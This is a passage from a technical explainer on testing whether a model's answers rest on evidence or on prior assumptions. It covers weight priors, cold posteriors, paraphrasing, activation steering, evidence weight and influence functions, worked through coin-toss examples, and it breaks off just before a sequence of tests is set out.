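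### Redundant weights

With a single hidden unit, the toy network's slope is the product uv, so many pairs of weights give the same line, as with the decay rate. Larger networks have more of this redundancy. Swapping two hidden units, or flipping the signs of both weights in a unit, leaves the network's output unchanged.

Kobialka and colleagues show that in a wide toy network, even when the data determine the slope exactly, each weight keeps a mean of zero and a variance close to τ². The two weights of a unit have a covariance of only the slope divided by the number of units, M, which is 0.01 for a slope of 1 and 100 units. Someone who compared each weight's prior with its posterior would wrongly conclude that the network had learned almost nothing.

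They call this resemblance *prior conformity* and give an approximate argument for why it appears in general. Near weights that fit the training data well, the weights can move in many directions without changing the predictions for the training examples. The data do not constrain the weights along those directions, so the posterior variance there equals the prior variance.

Their experiments on small real datasets, with up to 10 million samples from a posterior, were consistent with this. Weights in the middle layers closely resembled their priors, but weights in the first and last layers often did not. The weights were also correlated in complex ways, and the researchers found no sign that the networks were unaffected by the data.

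The argument covers changes to the weights that leave the network's predictions the same for every possible input, and a new prior along those directions has no effect on the predictions. It also covers changes that leave the predictions the same only for the training examples. A new prior along these directions can change the network's answer to a new question without changing how well it fits the training data, which is the effect that prior perturbation is meant to detect.

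### Fisher and Marzouk's exact mixture

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, found a way to see these differences without approximating the posterior. They took networks with one hidden layer and restricted the inner weights to a finite list of settings, each drawn from a normal distribution. The main experiments used 200,000 settings. The final-layer weights kept a normal prior.

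Once the inner weights have a fixed setting, the rest is Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution: a normal distribution for the prediction. The full prediction is therefore a weighted average of 200,000 normal distributions, and the weight of candidate j is

posterior share of j = ρⱼ Lⱼ / (ρ₁L₁ + ρ₂L₂ + … )

Here ρⱼ is the candidate's prior probability and Lⱼ is the probability it gives to the training data, averaged over the final-layer weights.

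With ten input variables, up to 98% of the candidates kept a share above one in a million, which is a fifth of their equal prior share of five in a million. With 100 or 1,000 inputs, and about as many training examples as hidden units, one candidate's share was often close to 100%. Fisher and Marzouk suspected that this was an artefact, because a random list can easily miss other settings that fit equally well.

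They therefore constructed 1,000 candidates that all gave the training data the same probability. The likelihoods then cancel in the formula, so each candidate's posterior share equals its prior share. The candidates still made different predictions for new inputs. When the researchers enlarged the training set, the hidden layer and the number of inputs in proportion, the variance of these predictions grew, so under this prior the network's starting point continued to affect its predictions.

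One objection is that the candidates were built using the training outputs, so nobody could have written this prior down in advance. The same objection applied to the models with holes in the brittleness debate. It has less force here because the constructed weights, taken one at a time, look much like draws from an ordinary normal prior with a slightly wider spread. A normal prior therefore probably gives such settings some probability, although the experiments don't show how much. Under the original random list, predictions seemed to narrow as everything grew, which Fisher and Marzouk think may also be an artefact. The result also doesn't cover a network of fixed size that receives more and more data.

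The mixture is close to ideal for testing an answer because an analyst who has calculated the likelihoods once can change the candidates' prior probabilities and get the new prediction immediately. But the list of candidates must be long enough to represent the possible inner weights, which is hard to achieve even for small networks.

### Why a new weight prior often changes little

For ordinary Bayesian networks, people usually change the shape or scale of the weight prior. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared normal priors with three alternatives, including the Cauchy distribution, which allows far more extreme weights. They tested three standard image datasets and seven approximate inference methods. Accuracy differed greatly between methods, but within each method it was almost the same under every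 prior.

Cheng and colleagues warn against concluding from this apparent robustness that priors don't matter. They point out that an earlier study, using a slower sampling method, had found that priors with heavier tails improved predictions. The faster approximations may therefore hide the prior's influence. If so, a perturbation test that relied on them would miss answers that depend heavily on the prior. Their measurements are also averages over test images similar to the training images, where one would expect the data to dominate.

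Changing a prior can have a large effect before training and almost none afterwards. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, varied the scale of a normal prior for a ten-class image classifier. The scale alone determined the network's confidence before training, from the minimum of 10% upwards, but after training the standard posterior had low confidence at every scale.

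What did change the confidence was the *temperature*, T:

cold posterior ∝ [p(data | θ) × p(θ)]^(1/T), with T below 1

Cooling the posterior resembles power-scaling, except that it strengthens the prior and the likelihood together. The most probable weights stay the same, and the distribution around them narrows. For the thermometer's sensor fault, a temperature of 0.5 turns N(2, 0.5) into N(2, 0.25). The result is the same assumption held with more confidence, so cooling can't test the prior.

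In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues showed that cold posteriors often predict better than exact ones, which shouldn't happen if the prior, likelihood and calculation are all correct. Some researchers blamed the weight prior, partly because the effect was stronger on smaller datasets. Laurence Aitchison blamed the likelihood because benchmark datasets keep images whose labels people agree on, which makes each label stronger evidence than the model assumes. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they stopped adding altered copies of the training images, but others still found the effect when they accounted for those copies more carefully.

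Cheng and colleagues used no altered copies and still saw a strong effect with methods that give each weight a separate normal posterior, but a weaker one with methods that resemble ensembles. At least part of the effect therefore seems to come from the approximations. Tuning the temperature for accuracy on familiar images also sets how confident the network will be on questions that its data don't cover.

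### Stating the prior over functions

Another approach starts from beliefs about the function and makes the network match them. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) matches a wide, shallow network to a chosen Gaussian process by adjusting both the weight priors and the units' response curves. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) trains a prior network to imitate random draws from a reference process, then fixes it and adds it to a trainable network. This method is a version of Osband and colleagues' random prior functions in which the user chooses what the random functions look like.

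Marek and colleagues give an example of a meaningful change to the prior. Two training points lie on the wrong side of an otherwise simple boundary between two classes. The boundary should bend around those points if the labels are reliable and stay simple if the labels are noisy. Changing one parameter of a prior on the predicted probabilities produced both boundaries from the same data. The obvious choice for this prior, the Dirichlet distribution, gives an invalid posterior when applied to a network's weights, so they had to cap its density.

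A stated prior over functions constrains a model only where someone imposes it. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) imposes one at a finite set of points in a model of ship movements, and recommends choosing points that typical ships pass through. Questions about very unusual manoeuvres most need testing for dominance by the prior, but they could fall far from all of these points. The answers would then depend more on the weight prior, which is hard to interpret.

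### Training choices that act as a prior

Most networks have no weight prior, but their training recipe has a similar effect. *Weight decay* adds a penalty proportional to the squared weights to the loss. If the penalty is w²/(2τ²) for each weight w, minimising the total gives the most probable weights under an N(0, τ²) prior, because the penalty equals the negative logarithm of that prior up to a constant.

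*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a weight prior constrains the weights throughout training, whereas random initialisation only sets their starting values. But weights that the training examples don't influence keep those values, as in Young's linear model.

The thermometer example shows how these choices affect an answer. The model has one weight for each fault and one training example, the total error of 4. The table gives the estimated sensor fault under several recipes.

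| Training recipe | Sensor fault | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, both weights start at 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Gradient descent, weights start at 1 and −1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 on both | 1.99 | 3.98 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 on the sensor, 0.03 on the display | 2.98 | 3.97 |
| Gradient descent from 0, stopped halfway | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Sensor weight in different units, gradient descent from 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
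| Sensor weight in different units, Adam from 0 | 2.54 | 4.00 |

In the last two rows, the sensor fault is √3 times its weight. Gradient descent then moves the sensor weight further than the display weight, because the sensor weight has more effect on the total. Adam adjusts the step for each weight and moves both equally. Both optimisers start from the same weights and fit the example perfectly, but their estimates of the sensor fault differ by almost half a degree.

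Stopping early also moves the estimate by a full degree, but only because it makes the model fit the data worse, so the change reveals nothing about the prior. Raising the weight decay on both weights tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, lowers the sensor estimate only to 1.90, so an analyst who varied nothing else would wrongly conclude that the answer is robust to the prior. Changing the decay on one weight relative to the other reveals the dependence. This is easy in a model with two interpretable weights, but nobody knows which of a billion weights to treat differently to express a given belief.

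With real networks, the altered model must also remain credible. In Das and colleagues' experiments, the starting weights mattered most under a training recipe that also made some versions much less accurate, so disagreement between those versions may reflect bad training more than missing evidence. Each variation also needs a complete training run, which rules the method out for most people who use large language models.

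### Changing the wording

With a finished language model, the cheapest thing to change is the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, had models answer several paraphrases of each question, several times each, and converted the answers to vectors that represent their meaning. They then split the variance of the answers:

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the averages for each wording

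They treat the part between wordings as epistemic uncertainty and the part within a wording as aleatoric.

Paraphrasing the questions helped detect mistakes. With 12 answers per trivia question from GPT-3.5, the total variance separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.835 when every answer came from one wording, and 0.874 when there were four wordings with three answers each. On a harder set of questions, the score rose from 0.692 to 0.720 with six wordings. In a separate comparison with six answers per question, paraphrasing improved the score more than adding irrelevant words or changing the system message, without lowering accuracy.

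But a method can detect mistakes without detecting missing evidence, and there are good reasons to doubt that the spread between wordings measures epistemic uncertainty. Cox and colleagues themselves attribute the spread to models that have learned too much about particular strings of words. In their tests, the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to wording than its base model. Chat training is unlikely to have erased much of the model's evidence about trivia, so the extra sensitivity probably has another cause.

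Sampling noise also affects the split. With two answers per wording, noise alone would put half of the variance between wordings, and the measured share was 53 to 55%. With six, noise alone would put 17% there, and the measured share was 26 to 38%. A high "epistemic" share can therefore be mostly the result of taking few samples.

The test can mislabel answers, flagging a supported one and passing an unsupported one. Suppose a model has read that one coin landed heads in 900 of 1,000 tosses, but gives heads a probability of 0.80 under one wording and 1.00 under another. For a second coin, which nobody has tossed, it gives 0.95 under both wordings. The variance between wordings is 0.01 for the first coin and zero for the second, so the test flags the first answer and passes the second. Similarly, the real models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment leaned towards heads under every rewording.

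Reversing the frame of a question has the same weakness. It can expose inconsistent estimates, such as 5% for harm and 80% for no harm, but consistent estimates of 5% and 95% could both come from the same unsupported prior.

### Personas, steering and stated base rates

Asking a model to answer as a cautious insurer or an optimistic engineer comes closer to changing its assumptions, but it is hard to tell whether the model has revised an estimate or is imitating how such a person talks.

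Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied a more controlled version. *Activation steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. To find the vector for a trait, they subtracted the average activations on prompts without the trait from the average on prompts with it. They then asked the model whether it would say various things, after showing it up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a given personality. A simple formula described the results:

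log odds of answering in character = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98.

Steering therefore shifts the log odds by a constant, as a new prior would, and examples add to the log odds, as evidence would. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log odds. With no examples and even odds, the probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the examples already contribute 6, it rises only from 99.8% to 99.97%. A prior perturbation should behave this way, changing the probability a lot when evidence is scarce and hardly at all when it is plentiful.

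That holds only for evidence in the prompt. The constant b already contains everything the model learned in training, whether from a thousand relevant documents or from none. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.90 in either case, adding 1 to the log odds raises it to 0.96, so we can't tell from the size of the shift whether training documents supported the answer.

Steering worked in only one or a few layers, broke down at high strengths, and had no clear effect on some models. It can also change beliefs other than the target. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model's belief about sadness in a story also changed its belief about anger.

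A *stated base rate* is an alternative prior described in the prompt. The prompt might ask the model to suppose that coins of this kind usually land heads about 20% of the time, with roughly the confidence of a Beta(2, 8) prior. A good Bayesian answer would then fall to 20% for an untossed coin and stay near 89% for a coin with 900 heads in 1,000 tosses. A model that answers 20% for both coins is repeating the instruction. A model that keeps its old answer for both may be ignoring the instruction, as the models without instruction training did when Gupta and colleagues stated a coin's bias in the prompt. The prompt must also present the base rate as a supposition, because a model could reasonably treat a reported frequency as new evidence.

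### What a valid perturbation needs

A perturbation tests for prior dominance only if it changes the starting assumption that bears on the question. It should also preserve the fit to the data, so that answers with strong evidence barely change. The alternative assumptions should cover the views that reasonable people hold. The table shows how well each method meets these conditions.

| What the analyst changes | Changes the relevant assumption? | Preserves the fit? | Covers reasonable views? | Cost |
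|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight prior | Sometimes, but the change may be empty | Usually | Hard to tell | Refitting the network |
| Prior over functions | Yes, near the points where it applies | Yes, if the inference is accurate | Yes, if people can state their views | Refitting the network |
| Prior shares in Fisher and Marzouk's mixture | Yes | Yes, if the candidates fit well | Only those on the list | Low after the first calculation, but only for small networks |
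| Starting weights, weight decay or optimiser | Often, by an unknown amount | Needs checking after each run | Hard to tell | A full training run each time |
| Temperature | No | Often improves it | No | Refitting or resampling |
| Paraphrase | Not reliably | Not always | No | A few extra queries |
| Steering | It shifts the final belief | Not for evidence from training | Only along known directions | Access to the model's activations |
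| Stated base rate | Only if the model uses it | Needs control questions | Yes | A few extra queries |

A prior over functions comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but it requires a Bayesian network and someone who can specify the alternatives. For a finished language model, the best available option is probably to state a base rate and test its effect on both the question of interest and control questions whose evidence is known. If the answer changes while the answers to well-supported control questions don't, there is good reason to suspect that the prior dominates it. If the answer doesn't change, the analyst still has to rule out that the model failed to apply the stated base rate. The natural way to check is with a control question that has no evidence behind it, such as the untossed coin.

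## How can one measure how much evidence stands behind a language model's answer?

An analyst can also change the model's evidence instead of its assumptions, for example by giving it ten new tosses of a coin rather than rewording the question or assigning a persona. The more evidence a reasoner already has about the coin, the less the new tosses should change its answer. If all ten land tails and the prior is flat, the estimated probability of heads falls only from 0.90 to 0.89 for the coin with 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, but from 0.50 to 0.14 for the coin with one head in two.

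The opposite approach is to remove evidence and see whether the answer stays the same. This is much harder with a language model, because most of its evidence comes from training, but it can distinguish some cases that adding evidence cannot.

### Counting a belief in observations

Li and colleagues define the *evidence weight* of a belief as the number of new observations that it is worth. To measure it, they show a model an old record of tosses with a proportion π of heads, then m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and ask about the coin. They repeat this with different proportions and fit the equation

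answer = c + a × π + S × κ

Here a is what remains of the old belief, S is the pull of the new tosses, and c is a constant. The evidence weight is

w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer, w is the number of old tosses, n. If the observer's prior is worth w₀ tosses, h₀ of them heads, the answer after all the tosses is

(h₀ + nπ + mκ) / (w₀ + n + m)

So a is n / (w₀ + n + m), S is m / (w₀ + n + m), and m × a / S equals n. With 64 old tosses, 16 new ones and a flat prior, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, which gives a weight of 64. With a Beta(95, 5) prior, a and S fall to 64/180 and 16/180, but the weight is still 64. The weight excludes the imaginary tosses in the prior, as a test for prior-dominated answers requires.

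### What 64 tosses are worth to a language model

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed the earlier tosses one by one, and others gave only the numbers of heads and tails. The models then estimated either the number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would give 64 tosses a weight of 64 in every case. The table shows the weights for five of the models.

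| Model | Listed tosses, next hundred | Summary, next hundred | Listed tosses, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed them and 9 to 151 when it summarised them. Larger models were no more accurate, as the weights were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in the six with up to 32 billion parameters.

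A belief can also have a large weight with no observations behind it. In some prompts, a source reported the coin's probability of heads. When asked about the next hundred tosses, one model kept to the reported figure after 16 contrary tosses. When asked about the next toss, it gave the same report as much weight as 54 observations.

The weights were much closer to the true number of tosses when the models reasoned before answering. Three of them wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, which gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 whether the tosses were listed or summarized. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Li and colleagues conclude that these models don't keep a count of their evidence and have to recover it from the text each time. Among the closed models they tried, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight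 near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the listed tosses.

This remedy works better for questions about coin tosses than for most others. A model asked about an election, for example, has no obvious number to report, because nobody knows how many coin tosses would provide as much evidence as a newspaper article.

Activation steering can test the method because it can give a model an answer with no evidence behind it. Li and colleagues added a steering vector once, at the end of a record of coin tosses, to make the model answer as if the record had contained more heads or more tails. New evidence exposed the unsupported answer in two models with 8 billion parameters. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the steering effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, while differences between real records kept 42% and 43% of their effect. An irrelevant passage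 about a library, of the same length as the new tosses, left the steered answers in place, so the new evidence must have undone them. The method failed in Qwen3.8-27B, where the steered answer kept 40% of its effect, compared with 29% for a real record.

### Evidence about scientific hypotheses

Unlike coin tosses, pieces of real evidence are rarely all equally relevant. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from published experiments in three areas of biology. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in one line of cancer cells. The model gives the probability that the hypothesis is true before seeing any evidence, and again after each of up to 16 related results, such as the effect of the same drug on other cells.

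They measure each change on the log-odds scale:

weight of evidence = log[p_after / (1 − p_after)] − log[p_before / (1 − p_before)]

Their unit is the deciban (dB), and 10 dB of evidence multiplies the odds by ten. "Weight" here means the strength of a new piece of evidence, whereas Li and colleagues use the word for a property of an existing belief.

After 16 results, Qwen3-30B without reasoning had moved furthest from its starting belief, by an average of 4.37 dB towards the truth. Claude Opus 5 had moved least, by 1.39 dB. Starting from even odds, those shifts would raise the probability given to the truth to 73% and 58%. But Qwen3 also had the worst Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome), at 0.334 compared with 0.277 for Claude Opus 5. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

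Igoe and colleagues explain the mismatch by comparing the size of each update with whether the hypothesis turned out to be true. If updates are the right size, hypotheses that just gained 10 dB should have ten times the odds of being true as hypotheses that started from a similar belief and barely moved. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the slope of this relationship was 0.13, where 1 is ideal, which means that its updates were about eight times too large. A version they trained to give accurate probabilities reached 0.89. Random variation in the sampled answers somewhat exaggerates the overreaction, but it is unlikely to account for a gap that large.

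A model whose probability shifts a lot may therefore be overreacting, so the size of the shift is a poor measure of how weak its earlier evidence was. For a single yes-or-no hypothesis, it doesn't measure this even in an ideal reasoner. Suppose the reasoner gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.90, then sees a result that is ten times as probable if the hypothesis is false. The odds fall from 9 to 0.9 and the probability to 0.47, whether the 0.90 came from a thousand experiments or from a guess. Predicting coin tosses is different because the reasoner is also learning the coin's bias, and a long record of tosses makes each new one less informative about that bias.

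### Imagined examples

The mutual-information term compares the predictions of different hypotheses, which a language model does not list. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, estimate it without them. They take a prompt containing some worked examples, add an extra question, let the model supply possible answers to it, and measure how uncertain the model is about the original question after each one. Then

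epistemic part ≥ entropy now − average entropy after the imagined answer

The bound holds because the imagined answer reduces uncertainty only by giving information about the hypotheses, so it can never remove more uncertainty than knowing the true hypothesis would. The average entropy on the right is therefore an upper bound on the aleatoric part.

For an untossed coin with a flat prior, the true epistemic part is 0.193 nats. One imagined toss changes the prediction from 0.50 to either 0.67 or 0.33, which lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.637 and gives a bound of 0.057. Ten imagined tosses would raise the bound to 0.155. To save computation, Jayasekera and colleagues add one question at a time and keep whichever candidate gives the tightest bound. For an untossed coin with a Beta(95, 5) prior, the bound after one toss is almost zero, so this method, like the mutual-information term, fails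 to detect confident priors.

The bound also assumes that the model learns from its prompt as a Bayesian would. The order of the examples should then not affect the predictions, so the researchers average them over several orders. The imagined answers should not change the prediction on average either, and the researchers discard extra questions that fail this check. They acknowledge that passing it does not guarantee Bayesian behaviour.

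On simple artificial problems, estimated epistemic uncertainty was lowest near the examples in the prompt and fell as the researchers added more, as it should. The estimates also helped a model choose among five buttons, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the rest 60%. In the worst 30% of runs, a model that explored according to its epistemic uncertainty lost an average of 0.09 per press compared with always pressing the best button. When it used total uncertainty instead, it lost 0.20, the most possible.

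The method did less well on real questions. The researchers showed a model 15 examples from one collection of yes-or-no questions and tested whether its uncertainty was higher for questions from another. The epistemic estimate did better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings, but its scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, and three were below the 0.50 expected by chance. Jayasekera and colleagues suggest that the collections may be too similar. The model may also have learned plenty about both subjects in training, in which case a lack of examples in the prompt would not mean a lack of evidence.

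### Predictable revisions

Imagined answers must leave the average prediction unchanged, which is an instance of the *martingale property*. A Bayesian reasoner's expected future belief equals its current one, because if the reasoner could predict the direction of a change, it should already have made it. After one head in two tosses, for example, the next toss will move the estimated probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.60 or 0.40 with equal probability.

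He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this across many questions by fitting

change in belief = β₀ + M × starting belief

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. If M is 0.10, a question that starts 0.50 higher than another will, on average, get a revision that is 0.05 higher. A positive score means that the model's revisions tend to reinforce its initial answer.

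He and colleagues used forecasting questions, debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. A second language model read each step of the reasoning and judged how strongly it favoured one answer. When six models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for the papers and 0.10 for the debates. On the forecasting questions, values of M further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. They did not establish the same link for the papers.

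A zero score does not mean the answers have any support, because a model that never revises its initial judgments scores exactly zero. The experiments also tested only how models reason about information they already have, and He and colleagues leave tests with new outside evidence to future work.

A negative score could be a useful warning when the evidence comes from outside. Suppose a reasoner gives half of a set of untossed coins a 95% chance of heads and the other half 5%, each as confidently as if it had seen a hundred tosses, but every coin is fair. After eight heads in 16 tosses of each coin, the high answers fall to 89%, the low ones rise to 11%, and M is −0.14. This would show that the starting beliefs were too extreme as a group, but not which of them lacked evidence.

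### Evidence in the prompt and evidence from training

As with steering, a model's response to these tests need not show how much evidence for the answer was in its training data.

The two reasoners from the earlier example both hold the belief Beta(95, 5), but one reached it from a flat prior after 98 tosses and the other started with it. If 16 new tosses all land tails, both answers fall from 0.95 to 0.82. An analyst can use evidence weight to distinguish the reasoners only if they can replace the 98 tosses with a different record and check whether the answer changes accordingly. This is easy when the record is in the prompt, but the analyst cannot replace a record that was used in training.

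A small change in a model's answer is ambiguous for the same reason. On genetic questions, one of the models that Igoe and colleagues trained gave the correct conclusion an average probability of 0.73 before seeing any evidence, and 16 results added only 0.05. On questions about which genes cancer cells need, it started near 0.50 and gained 0.18. Igoe and colleagues attribute the higher starting probability in genetics to variants that people tend to inherit together, because training examples about one variant carried information about another. Someone who looked only at the size of the change could easily have mistaken this evidence from training for a prior that resists new evidence.

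Li and colleagues suggest addressing this gap directly by fine-tuning two copies of a model to give the same probability, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other on that number alone, and then comparing how quickly their answers change. They have not yet run this experiment.

### Retraining without the evidence

Removing evidence does separate the two reasoners. Without the 98 tosses, the first reasoner's answer falls from 0.95 to 0.50, while the second has no tosses to remove and stays at 0.95. Removal shows the answer that the prior gives alone, whereas data cloning multiplies the data to see what the prior can no longer influence.

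Removing evidence to see whether the answer changes can also raise false alarms. Someone who starts with a flat prior and sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses will estimate the chance of heads at 0.50, and deleting every toss leaves that estimate unchanged because the prior happened to agree with the data. If an answer changes sharply when certain documents are removed, it depended on them. When it stays the same, the prior may happen to agree with those documents, or other evidence may support the answer.

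Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with small language models. They trained one on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts. Each fact linked two names, such as Poland and its capital, Warsaw, that appeared together at least ten times in the text. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. They then deleted the sentences that contained both names of each learned fact, and many that contained only one, and trained a second model on the rest.

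Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%, because gains partly offset the losses. The second model failed to learn 261 of the roughly 660 facts the first had learned, but it correctly answered about 160 others that the first had missed. Some of these gains probably came from removing competing answers. For instance, with "Warsaw" gone from much of the text, "Prague" could become the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

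About 400 answers therefore persisted after the researchers removed the sentences that most obviously supported them. Some may have come from something close to a prior, since a model that names a country's most frequently mentioned city will often name its capital. But the filter missed some ways of referring to people and places, and the researchers kept sentences that mentioned only a very common name, such as France, so the experiment can't show how many of the 400 were good guesses.

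Grammar depended more clearly on specific examples. One test measured whether a model preferred "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore". Removing sentences with this kind of construction lowered accuracy from 86% to 54% (guessing would give 50%).

Deciding which documents to remove would be much harder for a question about next year's election, because the relevant evidence could be spread thinly over millions of pages. Someone would also need to retrain the model for every question.

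### Influence functions

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The usual formula is

influence = g(question)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(example)

Each g is a gradient, a list of how the loss on that item would change if each weight increased slightly. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also improves the answer to the question. The matrix H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights, and multiplying by its inverse makes the weights move more in directions that the rest of the data barely constrain.

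The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is usually false for large networks. A language model's H is also far too big to invert, so researchers approximate it.

The formula can be accurate for one example and still fail for a group. Suppose a model's answer is the fraction of heads in 1,000 coin flips, 900 of which were heads. The estimated effect of removing one head is −0.0001, which is almost exactly right. Adding up that effect for all 900 heads predicts that the answer would fall to 0.81 without them, but it would actually fall to zero, because only tails would be left. Well-supported answers are especially prone to this error, because each document matters less when many others support the same answer.

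Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence functions against their retrained models, using only facts that the model had failed to learn without the deleted sentences. At most 35% of the ten sentences ranked most influential for a fact contained both of its names (at most 26% on Wikipedia), and most of the rest contained only one. The best method reached 86% on one grammatical construction. The problem seems to persist in larger models. They cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents stating a fact reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

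Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, validated their influence scores by retraining 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the highest-ranked sentences hurt grammatical accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But Dai and colleagues caution that the scores do not predict the size of the effect of retraining, and may miss redundant sentences that matter only as a group. Influence functions can therefore suggest which documents to inspect, but adding up their scores does not measure how much evidence stands behind an answer.

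### When the training run changes the result

Retraining with a different random seed can also change an answer. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one seed at each data size, so their experiment does not measure how much the list of lost facts varies with the seed.

*f-INE* (2025) proposes an influence method designed to allow for this randomness. The paper measures how much each example's scores vary across three training runs by dividing their standard deviation by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the dataset, this variation was 64% lower than with LESS, an earlier method. The improvement is large, but a relative figure does not show whether the remaining variation is small enough to trust a single document's score.

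In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution methods should predict how the data affect the whole distribution of answers across training runs. They find examples whose removal greatly changes this distribution without necessarily changing the average. They also show that influence functions follow from this approach without the usual assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped, so these functions may be better justified than their standard derivation suggests.

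For prior-dominated answers, the range across separately trained networks could show support that the average doesn't. Deleting the record of 500 heads in 1,000 tosses leaves the average at 0.50, but the networks' answers might then scatter around it. Checking this for one question with ten seeds would take twenty training runs, ten with the record and ten without. The method would still fail if every network learned to answer 0.50 without evidence, as happened in Young's ensembles.

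## How do the tests work together, and what should a predictor report when an answer is flagged?

Few people can afford twenty training runs to check one answer, so it matters whether cheaper tests can make up for each other's failures. The five-coin example from the beginning is simple enough that we can apply nearly all of these tests to it.

### The five coins under every test

The table starts with shrinkage. The next two columns show how much the posterior's standard deviation falls when an analyst squares the prior or the likelihood. The two after that show how far the answer moves under a Beta(2, 8) prior and the mutual-information term in nats. The next two columns show disagreement. In the "same prior" column, several reasoners know the same tosses and start from the coin's original prior. In the "different priors" column, one starts from the original prior, one from Beta(2, 8) and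 one from Beta(8, 2), and the figure is the gap between their highest and lowest answers. The last column shows how far the answer falls if the coin's next ten tosses all land tails.

| Coin and original prior | Shrinkage | Prior squared | Likelihood squared | Move under Beta(2, 8) | Mutual-information term | Disagreement, same prior | Disagreement, different priors | Fall after ten tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
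| 900 heads in 1,000, Beta(1, 1) | 0.999 | 0% | 29% | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 500 heads in 1,000, Beta(1, 1) | 0.997 | 0% | 29% | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 1 head in 2, Beta(1, 1) | 0.40 | 0% | 15% | 0.250 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| Untossed, Beta(1, 1) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.300 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.417 |
| Untossed, Beta(95, 5) | 0 | 32% | 0% | 0.750 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.086 |

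The coins fall into four groups. Two coins have well-supported answers, and one needs more tosses of the kind it already has. The two untossed coins both need a different kind of data. The flat prior's answer of 0.50 at least looks uncertain, but a reader could mistake the other coin's 0.95 for an answer based on data.

No column sorts the coins into these groups. Reasoners who share a prior and data always agree, so their disagreement is zero in every row. If each reasoner instead reported one random draw from the posterior, their disagreement would reproduce the mutual-information column. The mutual-information term and the response to ten tails both make the untossed coin with the Beta(95, 5) prior look fairly well supported. Shrinkage works well here, but it can't separate the two untossed coins, and it gave the wrong result for the thermometer's sensor fault.

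Changing the prior separates supported answers from unsupported ones, but it is poor at showing what kind of data is missing. With Beta(20, 80) as the alternative prior, the answer moves by 0.29 for the coin with two tosses and by 0.30 for the untossed coin with a flat prior. An analyst who saw only those figures would have no reason to treat the coins differently.

Together, the two power-scaling columns sort all four groups, but this is partly luck. If the analyst writes the model in log-odds, squaring the prior narrows the beliefs about the two untossed coins by 23% and 29%, which is too close to tell them apart. The two columns also give false alarms. For a coin with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses and a Beta(500, 500) prior, squaring either the prior or the likelihood reduces the standard deviation by 18%, yet replacing the prior with Beta(2, 8) leaves the answer at 0.50.

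### A sequence that sorts the coins

Three of the tests, run in the right order, give every coin the right diagnosis:

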